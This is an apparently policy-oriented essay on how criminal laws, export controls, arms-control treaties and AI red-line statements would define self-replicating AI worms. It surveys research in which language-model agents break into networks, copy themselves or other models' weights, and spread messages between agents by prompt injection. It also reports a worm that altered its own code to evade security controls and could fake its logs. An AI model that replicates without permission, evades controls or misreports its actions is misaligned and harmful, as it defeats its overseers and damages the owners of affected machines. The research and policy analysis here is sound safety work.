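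The amendments removed serious obstacles to defensive work. In *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017), Virus Bulletin had worried that the old text could hinder disclosing flaws and sharing botnets' command tools. But the members did not change the definition of intrusion software. Hinck noted that legitimate security products could still fall within it if they were not being used for disclosure or incident response.

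The exemption for updates is relevant to self-propagation because an update system is one of the lawful systems most similar to a worm. It puts new code on thousands of hosts without anyone approving each one separately. It differs from a worm because the hosts' owners agreed to receive the code.

The United States applied the revised entry in January 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. Its rule allows most exports without an individual licence, but exporters need one if they learn that someone will use the item against a computer "without authorization by the owner, operator, or administrator". After years of argument over technical functions, American officials relied partly on permission, as California does.

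### Red lines on AI replication

Calls to prohibit AI replication come from a different concern, that an AI system might copy itself against the wishes of the people responsible for it. The 2024 Beijing statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, includes a red line that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This covers both exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater ability. The statement has a separate red line against systems that can autonomously carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks, so a worm that used a language model might cross both.

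The words "and assistance" make the Beijing line much stricter than a requirement for approval alone. If an intruder approves everything that a self-copying agent will do and then disconnects, the agent has human approval but still crosses the line, because nobody helps it to copy itself from machine 2 to machine 3. The line also applies to what a system is *able* to do, so like any capability test it may cover ordinary coding agents.

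Other proposals are less useful on replication. The 2025 *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms". It warns of dangers including engineered pandemics and mass unemployment, but it has no red line on replication and leaves governments to choose the lines.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is much more detailed. The agreement would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for those above 10²², and restrict research that might lead to superintelligence. The main components in the paper's overview include chip controls, research limits and enforcement, but no rule on replication.

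The training limits would do little against a worm built on an existing model. Copying weights involves no training, and Scher and colleagues want people to be able to keep using current AI. They think their limits are practical to verify because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, but the worm that Guan and colleagues built ran its model on one such chip.

#### What "without explicit human authorization" leaves open

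The condition in the Beijing statement also circulates in a shorter form, "without explicit human authorization", which leaves out assistance. This changes the result in the ten-machine example. The intruder who launched the self-copying agent is human and explicitly authorized it, so a criminal's worm would comply with the rule. The shorter wording covers a system that escapes its developers but may not cover one that acts as its attacker intended.

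Drafters could reply that authorization has to come from someone entitled to give it, but they would then have to specify who that is, because the phrase alone does not. For a company's coding agent, that might be an employee, and for a military worm, a commander. If it is the owner of each host that receives a copy, the clause becomes the permission test in criminal law, and the attacker's approval is irrelevant.

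The wording also leaves unclear what the person has to authorize and when. An officer might approve machine 3, "the network of company X", or "whatever hosts the mission requires". All three approvals are explicit, but only the first is a per-target decision. Someone who sets a coding agent to approve all its own actions has also made an explicit choice, perhaps weeks before the agent copies itself and without thinking about copying.

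### The texts applied to the ten machines

The table shows how each text applies to the four versions of the break-in, assuming that the intruder had no permission from the company and that the small program in the last column copies itself from host to host.

| Text | Self-copying code | Remote sub-agents | Directed lateral movement | Malware calling a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 502 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
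| China, 1994 definition of a virus | Covered if it does damage | Not covered | Not covered unless the tool can copy itself | Covered if it does damage |
| India, section 43 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Covered | Covered if someone adapted the agent for crime | Covered if the tool is mainly for crime | Covered, but not the hosted model |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | Probably as under Budapest | Probably as under Budapest | Probably as under Budapest | Probably as under Budapest |
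| Wassenaar list, after 2017 | Covered on export if specially designed to generate or deliver intrusion software | Covered on export only if the parent agent is specially designed for this | Covered on export if the command software is specially designed for this | Small program possibly covered on export, hosted model not |
| Beijing statement, 2024 | Covered | Covered if a sub-agent counts as a new AI system | Not covered | Unclear whether the system includes the model |
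| "Without explicit human authorization" | Not covered if approval of the launch is enough | Not covered if approval of the launch is enough | Not covered | Not covered if approval of the launch is enough |
| Global Call and draft superintelligence agreement | No replication rule | No replication rule | No replication rule | No replication rule |

Only the Chinese definition and the Beijing line require copying or the creation of a new system, and only they clearly separate a worm from an ordinary operator-led intrusion. The laws of California and India and the two cybercrime conventions rely on harmful design or lack of permission, and treat worms and operator-led intrusions alike. But only a permission test separates the intruder's sub-agents from the software company's overnight tests. The Wassenaar list fits the problem worst, since it most clearly covers command software, which a self-propagating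 worm does not need.

### Why a criminal statute can be broader than a treaty

A definition as broad as California's works because other parts of the legal system limit how it is applied. The prosecution has to prove that the defendant acted knowingly, and prosecutors can ignore trivial cases. Section 502 also exempts acts reasonably necessary for an employee's work. The Budapest committee similarly advises officials to consider each offence's standard of intent when deciding what to charge. A case that does not fit one offence also often fits another. A Californian defendant who shows that a tool was not a contaminant can still be guilty of unauthorized access, so little depends on the exact boundary of "self-propagating".

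Export controls have fewer of these filters, which helps explain why the Wassenaar entry caused so much trouble. A licence requirement applies before anyone has done harm, and to honest exporters too. A broad licensing rule requires a researcher to apply for a licence before sending an email, whereas a broad criminal law may expose the same researcher to a small risk of prosecution.

A treaty restricting governments' own conduct would have even fewer filters. Unless the parties agreed otherwise, no prosecutor would choose which cases to pursue, and no court could compel an intelligence service to hand over its records. Each government would interpret the words for itself and might accuse a rival of conduct it tolerated at home. Intelligence services routinely break into foreign computers, so a ban on all software that takes information without the owner's permission would put most major powers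 in breach from the first day. They would refuse to sign it, or sign and ignore it.

Governments have accepted broad definitions partly because the definitions apply mainly to other people. China's 1994 regulations leave the army's computer systems to military rules, and the 2015 US export proposal exempted exports to or on behalf of the US government.

The Budapest Convention is broad and has 80 parties, but it obliges governments to prosecute individuals in their own courts, where the usual filters apply. Governments did not have to give up their own cyber operations to join. Drafters could copy its method if they wanted every government to punish criminals who release AI worms. They would hardly need a definition of self-propagation, because the existing offences already cover such people.

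A ban that binds governments has to be narrower, and the existing texts suggest combining the two tests. The software would have to spread by copying itself, which excludes most operator-directed espionage, and do so without permission from the hosts' owners, which excludes overnight tests and ordinary updates. The permission test would also help investigators, because the owner of machine 7 knows whether anyone had permission to use it and has more reason to answer than an accused government does.

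## How arms treaties have worded lines that can be checked

Because governments usually expect their rivals to cheat on arms treaties, drafters have looked for wording that an outsider can apply to a recovered weapon, a satellite photograph or a missile test without seeing the other side's orders. Much of that wording relies on physical properties that software lacks, so a treaty on self-propagation would need substitutes.

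### What sets off a mine

The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 prohibits anti-personnel mines, which Article 2 defines as mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" and that will injure, incapacitate or kill. It does not apply to command-detonated mines, which a soldier sets off by remote control. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), which argues for a treaty on autonomous weapons, explains the difference as one of control. The soldier can decide whom a command-detonated mine hits and when, but nobody makes that decision when a victim sets off a mine by stepping on it.

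The 1997 Mine Ban Convention has no permanent inspectors, so it helps that its definition can be applied to a single recovered mine. A specialist can examine the fuse without knowing what any commander intended. A 1996 protocol had covered only mines "primarily designed" for a person to set off. The drafters of the 1997 convention dropped "primarily" so that a government could no longer exempt a mine by arguing that it was mainly for something else. The parties still disagree about whether the convention bans some anti-vehicle mines whose fuses are so sensitive that a person can set them off.

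A self-copying agent resembles a victim-activated mine, because a person puts it in place and local conditions determine what happens next. Directed lateral movement, in which a person triggers each step, is closer to a command-detonated mine. However, a mine explodes only once, so a soldier who presses the switch has decided on the whole effect. An intruder who starts a self-copying agent on machine 1 makes one decision, and the agent can then compromise nine more machines without any further decision by the intruder.

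The trigger is also harder to identify in software. Soldiers can fire the American Claymore mine with a hand switch or rig it to a tripwire, and the convention allows the first use and bans the second. A government that keeps Claymores can get rid of the tripwire parts, and a visitor can check that they are gone. In an agent, the equivalent may be one setting that controls whether it waits for approval, and the operator can change that setting after launch.

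A lock inside the software could serve the same purpose as the fuse. The agent would not spread to a new host until it received a digitally signed command naming that host. Investigators who recovered a copy could run it in an isolated network to see whether it spread without such a command. If it did, they would know that the lock was missing or had failed, but a copy that waited might still spread under other conditions. The lock also would not prove that a person chose each target, since the operator could use a program to sign thousands of commands an hour.

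### One test that counts for a whole type

In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. It never entered into force, but both governments said they would respect its limits, and the United States abandoned them in 1986. One limit applied to missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. Satellites could photograph a missile silo but could not show how many warheads the missile inside carried.

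The negotiators agreed to count missiles by type. Once a side had flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them, even if it held only one. A similar rule applied to launchers. One observed test could therefore determine how hundreds of missiles were counted, even if no foreigner had inspected them.

The rule was designed to overcount. At two missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, some launchers held an older missile without such warheads, but the Soviet Union agreed to count every launcher there because the silos were hard to tell apart.

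SALT II had to distinguish bombers from tankers, which refuelled other aircraft, because both could be built on the same airframe. It required "functionally related observable differences" between them. The differences had to show that a tanker could not carry out a bomber's mission, so different paint was not enough. The Soviet Union agreed to give 31 of its tankers such features. The treaty also banned deliberate concealment that impeded verification, including encrypting test signals for that purpose.

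SALT II allowed each side one new type of light land-based missile, and treated a missile as new if its length, diameter, launch weight or payload capacity differed from an existing one's by more than five percent. In the 1980s American officials accused the Soviet Union of testing a second new type, the SS-25. Soviet officials called it a modernised SS-13, and the two sides argued about payload. Software has no type as stable as a missile's, and there is no agreed threshold of this kind for model weights. A new missile takes years to develop, but a developer can change an agent's harness in minutes and run it with different weights the next day.

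It would be better to define a type as all the copies that descend from one launch than as the model itself. If the model were the type, one criminal's worm built on an open-weight model would make every lawful download of that model count as a worm. If the launch defined the type, and investigators caught one copy compromising another host without an outside command, every copy from that launch would count as self-propagating, including copies that sat idle. Investigators would not have to prove separately how each machine was compromised, only that its copy came from the same launch, which is easier with records of the transfers than with the code alone.

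Observable differences would be useful for commercial agents. A company could give its sub-agents no tools or passwords for starting further agents, much as a tanker might have no bomb bay, and an examiner with a copy of the software could confirm this. Governments would be unlikely to accept the same rule for espionage. They want rivals to know about their missiles, because that deters attack, but a spying tool with a recognisable feature would soon stop working.

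### Conditions that a weapon must meet together

The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 bans weapons that scatter explosive submunitions, each weighing less than 20 kilograms. Some governments wanted an exemption for weapons that left few unexploded submunitions behind. That would have made legality depend on failure rates, which vary between a test range and a muddy field. Article 2 instead excludes a munition only if it has all five of these characteristics:

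- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and attack a single target object.
- Each has an electronic mechanism that destroys it.
- Each has an electronic feature that makes it inoperable, for example when its battery runs out.

An expert can check most of these conditions by taking one weapon apart. The German SMArt 155 artillery shell, with two sensor-guided submunitions, is outside the ban. The American CBU-105 bomb also uses sensors and self-destruction, but it releases 40 warheads and so fails the first condition, which limits their number. A weapon must meet every condition, so its manufacturer cannot make up for too many warheads with a better sensor.

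Software is much harder to count. A count of files would rise if one copy made a backup of itself. Dubber and Lazar imagine a version in which the model is split across many hosts, and drafters would have to decide whether the pieces were one copy or dozens. Hosts are easier to count because each has an owner, although one physical server can contain hundreds of virtual ones. Generations can also be counted. In the ten-machine example, all nine remote sub-agents are generation one, while a worm that spreads in a single line reaches generation nine on machine 10.

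An exclusion for agents could therefore set a maximum number of hosts, allow only a single generation of copies, and require a built-in expiry date. The history of Stuxnet, a worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, suggests that such limits need care. Stuxnet deleted itself from a USB drive after infecting three computers from it, and it was programmed to stop spreading in June 2012. The security company Symantec estimated that it had still reached about 100,000 computers by September 2010. The limit of three applied to each copy separately, so the total could keep growing as the worm made new copies.

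Even a limit on the total would be easy to avoid if it applied to each launch, since an operator could relaunch the software whenever it reached the maximum. The cluster munitions treaty likewise lets an army fire as many exempt shells as it likes, but shells are expensive and each needs a gun, while software costs almost nothing to relaunch. The count would therefore have to cover a whole operation, and investigators would need evidence that separate launches were part of the same one.

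### Purpose, types and quantities

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 uses purpose as its main test, because many poisons have ordinary uses. Toxic chemicals count as weapons unless a state intends them for permitted purposes such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Under this test, which specialists call the general purpose criterion, chlorine is lawful for purifying drinking water but is a chemical weapon when put in a bomb. Only the parts of the definition on munitions and equipment depend on design, although Human Rights Watch describes the prohibitions as covering both chemicals and equipment "designed to be used as weapons".

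The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors check quantities of chemicals, because they cannot observe a state's intentions. It lists the most worrying chemicals in schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors visit. A state may hold no more than one tonne in total of the chemicals in the first schedule. For other chemicals, inspectors can compare what a plant holds with what its declared business would need. The ban is not limited to chemicals in the schedules, so it also covers new poisons that have not yet been listed.

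Limits on quantity mean little for software, since one stored copy can become a million. The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar problem because it also refers to types and quantities, but a laboratory can grow a large stock from a small culture, and the treaty has no inspectors. Worry about losing control was part of the reason for the bans on both chemical and biological weapons. A 1969 report by the UN secretary-general, which Human Rights Watch cites, warned that people could control chemical or biological agents released into the air only as far as they could predict the weather.

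For agents, a treaty could use the hosts they reach and the permissions they have instead of quantity. Suppose a security company claims that its agent is for authorised testing and shows a contract that names a client's network. Copies of the agent on the machines of a firm that never hired the company would be inconsistent with that purpose, and investigators can establish this from the contract and the firm's records.

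Choosing which government purposes to permit is harder. If the list included intelligence gathering, a government could describe almost any worm as an intelligence tool until it damaged something. A useful precedent is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which covers lasers designed to cause permanent blindness "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions", so adding a second, lawful function does not make a weapon legal. Human Rights Watch notes that governments adopted this ban before anyone had used such a weapon, and that lasers remain common in eye surgery. A ban on agents that spread without permission could use the same wording, so that it would cover a worm even if the worm also collected intelligence.

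### What governments agreed about autonomous weapons

Negotiators have spent more than a decade trying to define autonomous weapons, and the definition depends on the absence of a person. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties. A group of governmental experts (GGE) has led the work on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) since 2017 and needs consensus to adopt anything.

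According to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), the disagreements over single words reflected national interests in a broad or narrow rule. In 2025 China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on the word "lethal". Most other states wanted to delete it, partly because it might exclude weapons that only injured people or damaged objects. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to require that a system identify, select and engage its targets, fearing that without "identify" it would cover guided missiles. States including New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it.

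The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25, quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological ...". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target with fatal results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Most worms would fall outside this description because they are not lethal, but its drafters faced several of the same problems as anyone defining self-propagation.

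#### Capability and the edge of the system

Just before the adoption, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained for the record that the paragraph should be read as depending entirely on what a system is capable of doing, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The group had considered wording based on a system's design purpose or primary function but had not adopted it. The Mine Ban Convention, by contrast, defines mines by what they are designed to do. A test based on capability prevents a government from defending a weapon on the ground that its crews always supervise it.

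A capability test is riskier for software because it could cover ordinary coding agents. The weapons text applies only to weapons, so it excludes warehouse robots. Without a similar limit, drafters would need another test to exclude lawful agents, such as whether the host owners gave permission.

The phrase "operating together" leaves open where the system ends. Earlier drafts required "functionally integrated" components, and the chair thought the new wording meant the same. In an analysis for EJIL: Talk!, Aurel Sari doubts this. Under the older wording, a military weather station that sent data to a missile battery was not part of the weapon, because the battery could fire without it. Under the new wording, the station might be part of the weapon, and so might any sensor in a network that could contribute to an attack.

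The same choice of wording would decide how a treaty treated malware that calls a hosted model. Under the older phrase, malware that cannot choose its next host without the model is functionally integrated with it, so the system that spreads includes the model. A public website that the malware only checks for the time would be excluded. "Operating together" could cover both the model and the website. The older phrase seems better for software because investigators could test it by disconnecting a component and seeing whether a captured copy still spreads.

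#### How much human involvement

The definition in the group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) required the absence of a human operator "in the execution of these tasks", meaning identifying, selecting and engaging a target. A system could still meet the definition if a person only set the target's parameters. The adopted sentence omits the phrase about tasks, so by itself it is less clear about when the person has to be absent.

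The report separately requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict. In 2025 most states had supported "context-appropriate human control and judgment" instead. In the new phrase, "human" describes only the judgment, so software could arguably supply the control. Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the change because, according to its delegate in a United Nations transcript, the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

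States also disagreed about what existing law requires. Bruun and colleagues report that in 2025 Austria and Pakistan argued that human control and judgment were implicit in existing law, while the United States regarded them as useful guidance. Turkey stated for the record in September that the references to control did not require constant, direct supervision in every phase of use. According to the transcript of a later meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose its form. At the same meeting, Austria regretted that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

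The United States and Russia forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI, according to a Washington Post report summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). This deletion is especially relevant to worms because the requirement was the closest the negotiations came to a human decision on each target. The two governments are unlikely to accept such a requirement for software that steals files after rejecting it for weapons that kill people.

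States may not accept any binding text soon. The United States, supported by Russia, India and Turkey, preferred something closer to guidelines (Le Poidevin, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, 2026). Human Rights Watch considered the weakened report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). But at the CCW's review conference in November, diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026).

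#### Approving a group of targets

For drafting treaty language on worms, the most useful part of the Geneva text may be how it treats approvals that cover several targets. The chair distinguished a "specific group of targets", which the people planning or carrying out an attack have determined themselves, from a category within which the system picks its own targets. His example of a specific group was a particular military formation they had identified. Choosing only a category does not take a system outside the definition, but the contrast implies that choosing a specific group can.

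In the ten-machine example, an intruder who gives the agent a list of machines 2 to 10 has chosen a specific group, while one who tells it to take any machine that holds contracts has chosen a category. "The network of company X" is harder to classify. It resembles the formation because a person picked out that one network, but they may not know which machines it contains. A treaty could remove the doubt by requiring a list of individual hosts, fixed before launch.

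A legal argument supports being this strict, at least in wartime. Sari (2026) argues in *Target Selection by AWS* that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object attacked. Nobody can therefore fully meet this duty when switching on a system that has yet to find its target. Sari also examines how operators and machines can divide the work of verification, so this argument does not by itself require a person to approve each host.

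A fixed list would also leave better evidence than a record of approvals in a government's files. If the treaty required the software to carry its list, investigators could recover a copy of the software from a machine and check whether that machine was on the list. A missing list would be a breach. But the rule would permit a worm with a list of a million hosts, so it would also need a numerical limit.

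## Experiments with AI agents that copy themselves

Researchers have built agents that do most of what the intruder's software did in the imaginary ten-machine break-in. Their experiments are useful for drafting because the builders know what moved to each new host, what chose that host and where the model ran. Most of the builders call the result self-replication, but the parts that moved differed between experiments.

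### Early tests of replication

People who test AI models first studied replication because they feared a model might escape from its developer. The AI evaluation organisation METR introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" in 2023. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) summarises this as a model deploying and spreading itself without human control.

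The UK's AI Security Institute later split this ability into parts. For its RepliBench test suite, Black, Stickland and colleagues wrote 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, taking a model's weights out of the developer's systems, setting up a copy on new computers, and keeping it running there for a long time. One group of tasks tests whether an agent can deploy copies of itself across a network and whether a copy can then do the same. Frontier models of 2025 were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto it and keep their access. The institute did not claim that a model that could do every task separately could carry out the whole sequence.

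Studies from about the same time at Fudan University in China reported that AI systems could replicate without human intervention. Guan and colleagues point out that neither these studies nor RepliBench tested whether an agent could spread by breaking into a varied network of machines. An agent could show much of the ability they measured by renting a server and copying itself there, which would harm no one. A treaty on attacks would therefore have to add to its definition that the host's owner had not agreed to the copying.

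### The Toronto worm

Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, ran the most extensive test of an agent that breaks into other machines. In each of 15 runs, they released one copy of their worm into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. The worm started with no information about the network and ran for seven days without further instructions. On average, it correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities per run, gained administrator control of 23.1 hosts and started a working copy of itself on 20.4. It reached about five generations of copies in a typical run and seven in two runs.

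The paper reports that the worm exploited 73.8 percent of the network, which is misleading because that figure divides 23.1 hosts by 31.3 vulnerabilities. As a share of the network's 33 hosts, it is 70 percent. The replication figure, 61.8 percent, is a share of all 33 hosts.

Each copy of the worm chose its own targets. A coordination service let a copy reserve a host so that no other copy attacked it at the same time, and the copies shared any passwords they found. No person decided on individual targets, so the worm clearly meets the condition about control that Fei and Dubber and Lazar have in mind. Whether it meets their condition about copying depends on which part of the worm has to be copied.

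#### Encoded and generated attack logic

Older worms carry ready-made attacks, which Guan and colleagues call encoded logic. Their worm uses generated logic, in which a language model analyzes the information the worm has collected about a host, proposes a way in, tries it, and changes the plan if it fails.

The model identified the right weakness in 82 percent of attempts but gained full control in only 44 percent, and about two thirds of the failures came from faults in the attack code it had written. The worm eventually took over hosts that had resisted several attempts because another copy could return with a new plan, whereas a fixed attack that failed once on a host would usually fail again. This made the worm slow, as each target needed hundreds of calls to the model, and it took about five days to reach half the network.

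Three hosts had flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on them, because its harness could look up published details of the flaws and pass them to the model. A "generated" attack can therefore draw on published information.

Generated logic rules out a treaty that lists prohibited attacks, just as King's argument about intrusion software ruled out such a list for export controls. It also means that investigators who recover a copy of the worm may not find the attack it used, since the model composed that attack for one host. Defining the banned software as "malware that generates its own means of spreading" would be risky, because a government could argue that the definition did not cover the Toronto worm, whose attacks were largely generated by the model but whose copying relied largely on code written in advance.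 The model was bad at installing software on unfamiliar machines, so the researchers wrote tools that packaged the worm's code, installed what it needed and started the new copy. The model was used in this process only when the tools had problems. With the tools' help, 88 percent of successful break-ins led to a working copy.

The worm sometimes altered its own code to get past security controls, although nobody had instructed it to. A test that required identical files would have missed the altered copies. The researchers did not treat the worm's logs as proof of its spread, because a worm that can rewrite its code can also write false logs. Instead, they checked each host directly for a running copy and for administrator access.

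#### Where the model ran

The worm is designed to install its model only on hosts with a powerful enough graphics processor, and copies on weaker hosts query the model on those machines. The 15 main runs did not test this arrangement in full. The researchers had 30 graphics processors and wanted to do all the runs in parallel, so they kept the model on a shared pool of servers outside the test network. The pool stood in for machines that the worm had supposedly taken over earlier. Each new copy sent its queries to its parent, which passed them back along the chain to the first machine and from there to the pool.

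In those runs, no model weights moved between hosts, and every copy depended on a single machine at the start of the chain. A defender who disconnected that machine would presumably have left all the copies without a model. Guan and colleagues describe their worm as having no single point of failure, but this claim rests on the design and a smaller experiment.

In the smaller experiment, the agent had administrator passwords for the five hosts meant to have graphics processors. It had to install the model on a host, start it, and launch a copy of the worm that used it. It succeeded in 68.8 percent of 32 attempts. On the same hosts, it launched a copy without a local model in 93.8 percent of attempts. Each half of the design worked separately, but in no run did the worm break into a host, install the model there and use that model to take over the next host. A ban on software that copies "its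 own model weights" would therefore cover the worm's design but not its behavior in the 15 runs it is known for.

### Claude installs Qwen

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, which describes tests in which agents did copy model weights to other machines. An agent had to find a flaw in a web application, use it to obtain passwords, and set up a model on the compromised host together with a copy of its own harness and prompt. A successful copy could then do the same to a new target. According to the abstract in the paper's linkpost, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33 percent. Among the open-weight Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, a large one succeeded in 6 to 19 percent of attempts and a smaller, newer one in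 33 percent.

The best results had improved quickly. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Claude Opus 4 had managed only about 5 percent in May 2025. Min (2026), in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, reports the researchers' conclusion that autonomous self-replication is "no longer hypothetical".

The 81 percent figure needs qualifying because only the Qwen agents copied their own weights to the new host. Claude and GPT have no access to their weights, which stay on their companies' servers, so the researchers had these agents install Qwen instead, as The Decoder explains, and treated this as a simulation of replication.

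Suppose Claude breaks into machine 2 and starts a Qwen agent there with the same harness and prompt. If the Qwen agent takes over machine 3, it will install Qwen again. Claude takes part only in the first step, so the 81 percent figure measures how often Claude could start an outbreak. The outbreak's growth would depend on Qwen, which succeeded much less often.

To people who worry about a model escaping, this was not self-replication, because Claude was not copied anywhere new. The difference doesn't matter to the owner of machine 3, who received a worm from machine 2 that would have gone on to machine 4. It doesn't matter under Cohen's mathematical definition either. A set containing both agents can be viral, because the Claude agent writes the Qwen agent and the Qwen agent writes another of its own kind. Both then count as viruses, although the Claude agent never copies itself. A treaty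 that defines self-propagation as a system copying "itself" would probably not cover the first step, which is the only one a person directly started.

Palisade was concerned both about people who release AI worms on purpose and about agents that replicate on their own initiative. Past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies listed autonomous replication as a capability to track, mainly out of concern about rogue agents. A ban on state cyber weapons targets deliberate release, so it makes sense for the ban to count Claude's first step as the launch of a worm.

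The tests provide less evidence about how an agent would choose its hosts. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes a chain of systems that the researchers had deliberately made vulnerable. The agents had to work out how to get into each system but, unlike the Toronto worm, did not have to search a large network for a promising one.

### Small models on household devices

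A worm that needs a powerful graphics processor can run its model on only a small share of the world's computers. Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, studied whether cheap household devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes, could run such a worm's model instead. In their October 2026 study, Anthropic warns that small models might soon copy themselves across such devices. The worm would spread slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling over days, but defenders could not stop it by turning off any single machine.

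They based the warning on several separate experiments. In one, they bought 15 Android television boxes for about $55 each and split a model with 26 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) across them. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) gives the speed as 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, so a 100-word answer takes about six minutes. Dubber and Lazar had guessed in 2025 that a worm with its model split across many hosts was still a few years away. The experiment shows that a model can be split across very cheap hardware, although people set it up and no worm was involved.

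The researchers also tested whether a small model could get another model running on unfamiliar hardware. A 9-billion-parameter model succeeded on 8 of 9 types of machine. In *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, Nolan (2026) reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at this kind of task rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. Later generations were therefore more capable than the first even though their weights had not changed, so comparing weights would miss this difference between a worm and its descendants.

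Only one of the experiments involved spreading from host to host. The researchers set up eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, behind a firewall, and placed a worm on one of them, directed by GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The worm reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. None of the other open-weight models completed the whole cycle.

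Zhou and Freeman call these evaluations simplified. The imitation devices had an open port that required no login, so the results are an upper limit on what the worm could do against real ones. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains that the devices were also too small to run GLM-5.2, so the model stayed on a separate server throughout. 华尔街见闻 adds that the worm installed an 8-billion-parameter model on each device instead of GLM-5.2.

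This is the same substitution as in Palisade's tests, but it matters more here. Claude handed the attack over to the Qwen agent it had installed, whereas GLM-5.2 kept directing the worm from its server. Turning off that server would have stopped the spread, just as a provider can stop malware that calls its hosted model. The worm described in the warning would have no such central off switch.

The warning depends on a forecast by Zhou and Freeman, who expect that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that small worms carrying their own weights may be possible soon after. Saxton quotes them as also writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Saxton ran a model with 1 billion parameters on a computer with 4 GB of memory and gave it control of three devices at home. It tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist.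 This was one evening's test of a very small model, but it suggests why the researchers had to choose between a model that fits on one cheap device and a model that can run an attack.

### Worms made of text

In some experiments, agents spread a message rather than a program. Many people now use agents that read messages, keep notes and write to other agents. An attacker can send such an agent a message with instructions to do something harmful and forward the message. If the agent obeys, the next agent receives the same instructions and may obey them too.

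*ClawWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a worm that travelled up to five steps from one agent to the next on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform with more than 40,000 active installations. Guan and colleagues describe an earlier example, RAGworm, which spread between AI email assistants through stored and forwarded mail. They distinguish RAGworm and similar attacks from their own work because the language model is mainly the victim, or the environment the worm spreads through, and does not plan the attack.

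A text worm doesn't need its own model weights or harness, because each agent it infects already has both. It is Type II in Webster and Malcolm's scheme, since the message contains its own description but the receiving agent does the copying. Cohen's definition also covers it, because any sequence of symbols can be a virus on a suitable machine, and here the machine is an agent that follows instructions in its mail.

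The word "software" may not cover text worms, because it ordinarily suggests a program and not a paragraph of English. A treaty meant to cover them would have to mention instructions addressed to an AI agent. It would also have to exclude harmless instructions, such as a notice about office hours that a manager's agent sends to every colleague's agent with a request to forward it to their teams. Permission is harder to judge here than with ordinary intrusions, because people deliberately give these agents access to their mail. A better test is whether the owner agreed to what the message made the agent do.

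An AI agent can also release a worm without copying itself. In an August 2026 test by Anthropic, Claude agents deployed self-replicating malware against each other. Such malware is a separate program from the agent, so a ban on "AI agents that copy themselves" would not cover an agent that only launched a conventional worm, even if no person had chosen the targets or ordered the launch.

### Which part counts as the copy

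| Experiment | What moved to the new host | What chose the next host | Where the reasoning ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto worm, 15 main runs | The harness | Each copy, using the model | On shared servers outside the network |
| Toronto worm, graphics-processor test | The harness and the weights | The researchers | On shared servers, then on the new host |
| Palisade, Qwen agents | The harness, the prompt and the agent's own weights | The agent, along a prepared chain | On each compromised host after the first step |
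| Palisade, Claude and GPT agents | The harness, the prompt and Qwen's weights | The agent, along a prepared chain | On the company's servers, then on the new host |
| Anthropic, imitation Android devices | The worm program and a small model | GLM-5.2 | On a separate server |
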